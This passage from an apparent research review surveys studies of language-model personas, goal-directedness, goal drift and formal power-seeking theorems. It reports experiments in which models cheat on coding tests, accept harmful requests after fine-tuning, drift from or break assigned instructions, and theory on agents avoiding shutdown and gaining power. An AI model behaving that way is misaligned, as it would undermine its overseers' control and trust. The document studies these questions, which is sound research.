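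Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can produce agents from scratch, as it did in chess and Go, and that much more of it could make language models less like characters. Developers increased it substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues' impression from working with the models is that the persona account didn't become less accurate. This evidence is informal, so controlled experiments carry more weight.

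### Preferences across changes of character

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In their prompt, a user assigns one task to heads and another to tails, then starts to say how the coin landed, and the model completes the user's sentence. In one version, heads meant a dice problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it favoured the outcome assigned to the preferred task, whereas its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

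The chooser of the coin's result therefore seems to share the Assistant's preferences, even in the user's turn. This rules out a strict version of the simulator account, in which a trained model only predicts what a user would write. Marks and colleagues offer three other explanations: the network itself has acquired the preferences, it predicts stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. Repeating the test after telling the model to play a malicious assistant could help distinguish between these explanations. If the coin then favoured the poisoning task, the preference would belong to the current character.

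In a related experiment, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*) had two open models choose between pairs of tasks and gave each task a score based on those choices. They trained a linear probe to predict the scores from hidden states, using only the default Assistant, then applied it to other characters created with prompts.

One of these characters was evil, and its preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.146). The probe's predictions for the evil character had a correlation of +0.243 with that character's own preferences. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, that correlation should have been close to −0.146. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the probe rated harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones when the Assistant was active, but 1.15 points above them when the evil character was.

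The probe's direction also affected choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the hidden states for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six characters, the chance of choosing a given task rose from about 5% with the strongest push against it to about 95% with the strongest push toward it.

These characters appear to share some of the machinery for representing preferences, but the preferences themselves depend on the character. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences beneath the characters and found no clear evidence of one. This counts against a single agent with fixed preferences behind every character, at least for choices between short tasks. But a correlation of 0.243 is weak, and they could have missed an aim that doesn't affect choices between these tasks.

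### Effects of training one character on the others

OpenAI found by accident that training one character can change others, which is evidence against treating each character as a separate agent. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality gave unusually high rewards to metaphors involving creatures, and goblins began to appear outside that personality too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

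By those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses, so the habit stayed largely with the character that OpenAI had rewarded for it. Later training may account for some of the spread to other characters. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. If that happened here, the characters needn't share an aim or even a mechanism.

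*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a trained behaviour spreads from one system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, to others. The researchers trained 120 versions of two small models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests. They trained each version with one of 15 system prompts, then compared how often the behaviour appeared under that prompt and under other prompts.

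Behaviours spread more widely when the training prompt produced hidden states close to those of the model's default character. The correlation between distance from the default and how confined a behaviour stayed to its training prompt was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether closeness causes the spread, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then trained it to cheat under that prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others, and adding that step eliminated the gap. Matching the playful prompt to other characters also narrowed the gap, but by less.

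They propose that a shared default character influences all the others, so an instruction can change the model's behaviour without fully replacing the default. After they trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, it accepted all of them. When prompted to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, compared with 0% before the training.

A character that appears only in fiction can affect how the Assistant behaves. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations where the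 user insulted it.

The effect depended on how much the characters had in common. When helpful people in the stories had one odd habit and dismissive people had another, the Assistant mostly picked up the helpful people's habit. When a system prompt made the model unhelpful and dismissive, it became more likely to show the dismissive people's habit. Neither a single agent that learned equally from every part it played nor a set of fully separate characters would show this pattern. The researchers think their results may conflict with the persona selection model, since the stories contained no AI characters. The conflict seems mild, because that model already allows the Assistant to draw on human characters.

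How far a behaviour spreads also depends on how developers train it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trained behaviour in the subject they were trained on and in others. After a standard statistical transformation of the rates, the results fell close to a single line, even across different sizes of Qwen and Llama models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour. Training only the later layers gave a flatter line for unsafe behaviour, meaning that those models still learned it in the training subject but showed less of it elsewhere.

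Zhao and colleagues limited the spread during reinforcement learning by penalising changes to a reference character. Without the penalty, models cheated on 42 to 55% of tasks. With it, they cheated on at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and kept their gains in accuracy. Rewarding a model for results therefore doesn't have to give all its characters the same habits, though these experiments trained small models on short tasks and don't show what much longer training would do.

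## Measurements of goal pursuit in multi-turn tasks

We can measure how well a model's actions serve a goal over many turns without deciding what chooses its tokens. The obvious measure, success rate, also depends on skill, so failure doesn't show that the agent lacks the goal. A beginner who thinks hard about every chess move and still loses is trying to win, while a grandmaster can win a casual game without much effort. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) has the same problem, because a skilled agent scores higher than a clumsy one with the same goal.

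### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses the abilities it has to pursue the goal in its prompt:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{model}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{able}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\bar{R}_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average return on the task, $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$ is the average return from random actions, and $\bar{R}_{\text{able}}$ is the highest average return a policy with the model's level of ability could get. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

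To estimate those abilities, the researchers split a task into subtasks and test the model on each separately. In the simplest task, the model gets three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. In the separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulate an agent that makes the same estimation errors, picks the two blocks that seem tallest, and stacks them.

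With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the tallest two averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's estimates are good enough for towers of 17.2 cm, but it builds towers of 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. A model whose estimates were good enough only for 16.5 cm would score 1 with the same towers.

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest two-block tower, as described above.
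- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- Plan and execute: also build those two towers move by move. The environment replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to 20% of its status messages.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The tests covered Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but still seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks.

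All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best available.

The scores also differed from success rates. No model was perfect at planning and executing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built towers as well in the full task as in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower.

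One possible explanation is that models get worse as the conversation gets longer. To check this, the researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length wasn't the whole explanation. Encouragement in the prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash a little, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

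A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and measuring a block twenty times conflicts with both. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and other goals could have weakened that pursuit.

These results are also old, because the researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025 and developers have released several generations of models since then. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The 2026 studies below cover some newer models but measure other aspects of goal pursuit.

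### Navigating a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on finding a path through a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. The figure was 100% on grids without obstacles and 66.6% in mazes.

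The researchers then rotated, reflected or transposed each grid, or swapped its start and goal. These changes don't make a grid harder, but a habit such as usually moving right would stop working. The researchers found no significant difference in any measure of performance across 300 pairs of grids. This supports the claim that the model was heading for the goal square and not just repeating habitual moves.

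They also added keys to some grids.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs in which the model took the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the path | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model could therefore pursue an instrumental goal, fetching a key to open a door. But the key still influenced its moves when there was no door. In those grids, 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key, although it made few mistakes overall.

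The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. The prompt could also explain this association, because it described how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must take the key before it can open a door. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by leaving out those instructions, or by using them with an object that has no such role in games.

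### Maps and plans inside the model

An agent can make a bad move because it represents the positions of objects incorrectly. To check for this, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states. Before the model reasoned about its move, a small neural network probe could identify about 70 to 75% of the squares correctly. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were imprecise but usually close to the true ones, within two squares on average even on the largest grids.

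Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right, so many mistakes could fit an inaccurate map by chance. The decoded maps also explained slightly fewer of the model's moves overall than the real grids did (82.5% compared with about 87%).

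Other probes tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The table gives the results for the best probe.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the decoded map | 75% | 60% | – |

After reasoning, the hidden states contained more accessible information about the next move and less about the grid. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better before reasoning. It predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. That baseline is weak, because a probe could beat it just by learning that agents often move several squares in the same direction.

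The researchers also tried to change the model's move by patching in activations from runs where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Patching a single layer failed in all 456 attempts, while patching every layer always worked. We therefore don't know whether the model uses the particular information the probes found.

Hiding parts of the grid made the task much harder. Even GPT-5.1 with reasoning retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Partly hidden grids are the more typical case in the episode-level framing, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these mistakes came from poor ability or weak pursuit of the goal.

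### Token probabilities and behaviour across runs

In the grid-world study, the probability of the token that names the model's move approaches 1 once the model has finished reasoning. The researchers therefore measured the model's uncertainty by running it ten times on each grid and counting how often it made each move, rather than by using that probability.

The two measures differ because the probability of a move $a$ from a position $s$ depends on all the reasoning texts $z$ that the model might write:

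$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\, P(a \mid s, z)$$

In any one run, the model has already written a particular $z$, so the token's probability is only the last factor. Suppose that, from the same square, the model reasons its way to "up" in six runs out of ten and to "left" in the other four. The final token's entropy is close to zero in each run, but the entropy of the move across runs is 0.67 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin flip.

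The token-as-action framing still includes this uncertainty, but it lies in the reasoning tokens, where the model might have written something different, and none of those tokens is labelled as the choice of a move. An observer who looks only at the last token would think the model was firmly committed to going up in one run and to going left in the next. To measure how firmly a model pursues something, we have to treat the whole response as the action and sample it repeatedly, or compare whole episodes.

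Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use repeated runs to ask whether models fail in a consistent way. They divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal should have high bias. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They took at least 30 samples per question in most of their tests, which included science questions and software repair.

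Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

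For software tasks, the measure compares the model's results on each test with a perfect result. If the model's code passes a particular test with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is $p$. A model that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, while one that always fails has an incoherence of 0. The model that always fails may lack the skill, so bias need not come from a wrong goal. Variance doesn't rule out a stable goal either, since an agent with one could try a different unsuccessful repair each time.

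Comparing runs within each task is more informative. Hägele and colleagues split each task's runs into shorter and longer ones. The two groups had similar scores, but errors in the longer runs were considerably more incoherent. This is evidence against a stable wrong goal in those tasks. The researchers saw no meaningful mismatch there between what training rewarded and what developers intended, and they expect bias to matter more where one exists.

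### Drift away from an assigned goal

An agent may start out pursuing its assigned goal and later stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), using a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and the simulation made these goals conflict. At each step, the agent received market news and emails and then bought or sold stocks.

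The main drift score compares an agent's behavior in runs with and without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that serve its goal in the run without pressure and 60% in the run with pressure, its drift is 0.2. A model that is bad at choosing stocks should do badly in both runs, so the comparison partly adjusts for ability. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent fails to sell stocks that no longer serve its goal.

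In the first experiment, emails and news stories pushed the agent toward the other goal for 30 steps without ordering it to switch. With a simple prompt, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one greatly reduced the drift.

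The second experiment tested whether an agent would start treating a means as an end. The agent had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 steps to help it reduce emissions later, then switch to reducing them. The longest version ran for about 90,000 tokens before the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest version it often failed to sell its old ones, with an inaction score of 0.72.

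Further tests examined why the agents drifted:

- Replacing the profit-seeking phase with one repeated token of the same total length caused much less drift, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause.
- Replacing the agent's earlier responses with random strings caused more drift as the number of strings grew. The agents seemed to continue whatever pattern they saw.
- Clearing the conversation but keeping the stocks removed the tendency for drift to increase with longer phases, so the size of the portfolio didn't explain it.

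The researchers conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy patterns in their own history, though they call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive.

### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Given a strongly worded prompt to maximise profit, all of them resisted the pressure almost perfectly for 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

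The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave them the history of a 30-step run by GPT-4o mini and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the models continued the same drifting run, so we can't tell how much the result depended on the details of that run.

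In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude usually did so when it could reason first.

This drift resembles the behaviour of a predictor that infers which character is writing a text and continues in the same way. This explanation fits Qwen3-235B better than GPT-5.1, which followed the instructions despite a history that contradicted them. Unclear instructions may also have caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5 mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

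The setting also matters. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues suggest this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they didn't test this explanation.

### How a model keeps track of its goal

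An experiment on a model's internals may help explain why the model's history has so much influence. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose output represented the next step. From this output, they could get a correct description of the step more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began writing the code for it.

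When the researchers copied the representation from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The C++ tokens differed from the Python ones, so the heads had represented what to do rather than the exact text to write.

This representation lasted while the model wrote the code for a step, which is puzzling because information in a transformer has to move up at least one layer each time it passes to a later token. A goal that forms in the upper layers can therefore pass through only a short series of tokens before it runs out of layers. The researchers propose that the model keeps rereading the goal in the prompt, compares it with the work done so far, and continues with whatever remains. When they changed what the attention heads read from the prompt halfway through a step, the model switched to a different step.

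If agents generally work this way, their goal lasts because its description is still in the text. This would fit Arike and colleagues' finding that a long stretch of repeated tokens caused little drift, since the model could still read its instructions. A history of actions that served another goal could interfere more, because the model also uses that history to decide what to do next. Nobody has tested this link directly, and the steps in the programming tasks were short and stated in the prompt.

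### Goals that nobody assigned

Some agents in these experiments clearly pursued an assigned goal. They reached it on rotated grids, fetched a key when they needed one, and kept investing for profit despite pressure to stop. But the prompt supplied the goal in every case. Arike and colleagues restrict their conclusions to such goals and recommend separate research on goals that models acquire in training.

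Coding agents provide some evidence about the influence of training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests in a row, with standing instructions that favoured one value and code comments that argued for an opposing one. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to skip a repeated login check to save time, while the comments called for tighter security. GPT-5 mini followed those instructions at first but was breaking them in every run by the ninth request. When the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it showed little drift.

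The researchers attribute this asymmetry to values learned in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy and security in some tests, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. But a learned value isn't necessarily a goal the model pursues on its own. Haiku rarely broke its instructions without the comments, so the value mattered mainly when something in the code appealed to it. The comments may also have been more convincing in one direction. One contained a mandatory privacy rule from the legal department, which an agent could reasonably treat as a new instruction from its employer.

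Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task and told them they could do what they wanted. He ran agents based on each of six models three times, for ten cycles each, with a memory that lasted between cycles. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in every run, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in all three runs, and the other models varied.

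These tendencies are stable, but Szeider ran each model only three times and with low sampling randomness, which makes runs more alike. The prompt also described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that even an agent that sets its own tasks works within the limits of its system prompt and software. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design.

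His experiment didn't test whether the agents would defend their projects. To test this, an experimenter could delete a project's files, offer an easier way to finish it, or assign an unrelated task and see whether the agent returned to the project afterwards. An agent would show much stronger evidence of a goal of its own if it kept working toward the same result under many different prompts, changed its methods when one failed, and gave up some success on its assigned tasks to do so.

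## Power-seeking arguments when the state is a text

Some of an agent's behavior seems predictable even when its goal is unknown. Money helps with most goals, and an agent can't achieve any of them while it is switched off. So agents with very different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, an idea known as instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea in theorems about Markov decision processes. The theorems' predictions for a language model depend on whether the reward is for the text itself or for conditions in the world that the text can change.

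### What the theorems count

The theorems assume a finite MDP whose full state the agent can see, a reward that depends only on the state, and a policy that is optimal for that reward. The most widely applicable ones concern agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. Only the rewards in the states where such an agent finally settles affect that average. In the simplest case, this is a single end state that the agent never leaves, such as the "game over" screen in Pac-Man.

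"Most reward functions" here refers to a count over the rearrangements of a reward function, each of which assigns the same numbers to different states. If one action leads to a set of end states, and another leads to a separate set that is at least as large, then at least as many rearrangements make the second action optimal as make the first optimal. This holds for any starting reward function, so it doesn't require a particular distribution of rewards. If the rewards are also independent draws from one distribution, the second action is at least as likely to be optimal.

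In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one end state, while moving away keeps thousands available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the best return available from it, averaged over reward functions and excluding the state's own reward. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and only the end state counts, a state that can lead to $k$ end states has power $k/(k+1)$, the expected maximum of $k$ draws.

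An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an action leading to a state with power 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while an alternative leading to a state with power 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most rewards.

### Counting seven responses

Suppose a model can write a, b or "stop", and its text can contain at most two letters. There are seven complete responses: the empty one, a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. Only the empty one begins with "stop".

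If the seven rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each response is equally likely to be the best. Stopping at once is then optimal with probability 1/7, opening with *a* with probability 3/7, and opening with *b* with probability 3/7. Counting rearrangements gives the same ratio, since seven different rewards can be assigned to the responses in 5,040 ways, and 720 of these give the empty response the highest reward.

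So writing something is optimal for six in seven reward draws, and a and b are equally often the best first letter. The power of the empty page is 7/8. It falls to 3/4 after either letter and to 1/2 after "stop".

With a realistic vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, more than 99.999% of all possible responses run to the length limit, whatever that limit is. Nearly every random reward would therefore be highest for a response of maximum length.

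This prediction is about longer text and has nothing to do with resources or control. A model that writes "aa" instead of stopping gains no influence over anything beyond the text. A length penalty also easily reverses the prediction. If the seven rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the developer subtracts 0.3 for each letter, stopping at once is best in 58% of draws.

### Why a full history forms a tree

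When the state is the text so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, because every token stays in the text. The only way to reach ab is to write a and then b. A diagram of the states is therefore a tree whose branches never rejoin. In many games, by contrast, different moves can lead to the same position.

"Stop" differs from the other options only because nothing comes after it. If every response has the same length and "stop" isn't an option, all the branches at a given point have the same size and shape. Suppose some reward makes "a" the best opening. If we swap the reward of each string that begins with "a" with that of the matching string that begins with "b", then "b" becomes the best opening. Each rearrangement of the rewards that favors "a" therefore pairs with exactly one that favors "b", so neither letter has an advantage.

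Any environment becomes a tree if its state includes a complete record of the agent's actions. *MDPs are not subjective*, a blog post by Alexander Turner, quotes a critic's example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, every choice leads to an equally large branch, so the differences in power disappear. The critic concluded that the theorems depend on arbitrary modelling choices.

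Turner replies that the choice of MDP isn't arbitrary, because the way developers encode states and actions for the agent determines it. For example, it is a fact about Pac-Man's encoding that the "game over" screen is not an astronomical number of different states. If it were, dying would be attractive under most rewards.

For language models, this reply strengthens the critic's point, because a model's input usually is a record of its own actions, even when it is operating a computer. If the reward can depend on any detail of that record, the states form a tree and instrumental convergence largely disappears. Allowing such rewards also makes every language model optimal for some reward on its own text.

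Developers' rewards are usually more restricted. A unit test, for example, gives the same result for all histories that leave the same code in a repository. Writing the state as a full history doesn't change the problem if we still count only rewards that treat those histories alike. The important question is therefore which differences between histories can affect the reward.

### A key that opens more outcomes

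Suppose the model now controls a character in a hall with two locked doors. If the model's first letter is a, the character picks up a key. A second letter then takes the character into the red room (a) or the blue room (b). If the first letter is b, nothing happens, and the doors stay locked whatever the model writes next.

The seven responses are the same as before, but they lead to only four final conditions: the hall without the key, the hall with the key, the red room and the blue room. Four of the responses (the empty one, b, ba and bb) lead to the hall without the key. The table gives the share of reward draws in which each first token is optimal, counting a tie for every tied token.

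| What the reward depends on | Possible outcomes | a (take the key) | b | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact text | 7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| The final location and who has the key | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The final location only | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When the reward depends on the world, a and b no longer tie. The tokens and the tree of texts are the same in every row, so only the reward can explain the change. Stopping is now as good as writing b, so longer text has no advantage unless it changes something in the world. In the bottom row, taking the key is always among the best choices, because the character can still stay in the hall after taking it.

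The effect's strength also depends on how much of a run the reward covers. Suppose the model either takes the key or doesn't, and then writes ten more letters. Each letter sends the character to the red or the blue room if the model took the key, and otherwise leaves the character in the hall.

- If the reward depends on the final room, two of the three outcomes require the key, so two in three draws favour taking it.
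- If the reward depends on the whole sequence of rooms, there are 1,024 possible sequences with the key and one without it, so 1,024 in 1,025 draws favour taking it.
- If the reward depends on the whole sequence of actions, there are 1,024 sequences on each side, and the advantage of the key disappears.

These counts measure how many outcomes the reward can distinguish, regardless of their importance. Suppose that in the original version, the letter b picks up a pen and the next letter is written on the wall of the hall. If the reward depends on the character's location and the writing on the wall, the key and the pen each give access to three outcomes, so they tie. To predict that an agent will prefer money or computing power, we must also argue that these give access to more of the outcomes its reward distinguishes.

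A single response can affect a shared world too, for example if it is a program that someone runs. But the model can't gain new options from the world until the response is over. In a longer episode, the model can obtain a password in an early response that makes new outcomes possible later. Power in the ordinary sense is therefore easier to represent in the episode-level framing, although the reward still has to depend on those outcomes.

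### When options can't be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a more general version that doesn't need an MDP. His agents move through a finite decision tree and maximise expected utility over its final outcomes. Their utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no pattern ruled out, though agents almost never value all outcomes equally. Tarsney proves that if one choice offers every lottery over outcomes that another offers, plus new ones, an agent with random utilities is more likely to make the first choice. Taking the key in the bottom row of the table is an example.

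Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no general answer. Tarsney proves this with a pair of options, which we can apply to seven outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other six equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/3, leaving each of the others at 1/9.

An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 8/9. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest prefers the second, which gives it 1/3 instead of 1/6. We can't say which option offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

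Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and pursuing power is risky. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal.

Power in his sense doesn't have to reduce anyone else's power. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict only if they want different things and won't give way.

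### Trained policies are not optimal policies

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is another, more specific reason for language models to differ from the optimal policies in the theorems.

Suppose the reference model stops at once 90% of the time and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the formula for the best penalised policy, the lowest possible probability of stopping at once is

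$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of an empty response is at least 77%, even if that response has the lowest reward and all the others have the highest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the minimum drops to 0.04%. Without the penalty, only one in seven random reward functions would favour stopping. Counting the reward functions that favour stopping is therefore a poor guide to behaviour if training keeps the model close to its starting point.

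Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reply that the argument doesn't need optimal policies. It needs a training process that developers can retarget by changing its settings, such as the reward. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $\theta$ be the settings. The process is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ such that

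$$P(A \mid \theta) > P(B \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; P(A \mid \phi\theta) < P(B \mid \phi\theta)$$

for every $\theta$. If $n$ rearrangements work and never produce the same settings twice, at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$.

In the example with seven responses, $A$ is stopping at once and $B$ is writing something. Whenever the empty response has the highest reward, we can swap its reward with that of any of the other six, so $n$ is 6 for an optimal model. A model that always stops, whatever the reward, isn't retargetable. A model that picks one of the seven responses at random passes the test trivially, because it writes something six times in seven under every reward. The tendency can therefore appear in a system that has no goal.

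Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the reward can't make it go elsewhere. A better algorithm might learn to reach a sword three rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget, and so will more often produce agents that seek power.

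The power-seeking argument depends on what developers can retarget. Suppose the character in the game will die unless it first climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. If developers can retarget training among first actions, most settings lead to one of the other four actions, and the character dies. If they can retarget it among final outcomes, most settings lead the character down the ladder, because most outcomes require it to survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability among first actions less worrying, but also less useful.

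For a language model, training that rewards particular wording is like the first kind, and training that rewards the results of a long run is more like the second. Both kinds of training can treat each token as an action.

### Real rewards are not random

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) objects that developers choose rewards deliberately. We want to know what will happen given their choices, so a theorem about arbitrary rewards shows at most that developers need to use some judgement in choosing. Choosing a safe reward may be hard, but that claim requires a separate argument.

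Thorstad also argues that the theorems support a weaker conclusion than predictions of catastrophe require. An agent that keeps its options open and avoids shutdown isn't necessarily trying to take control of humanity. Most agents also have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

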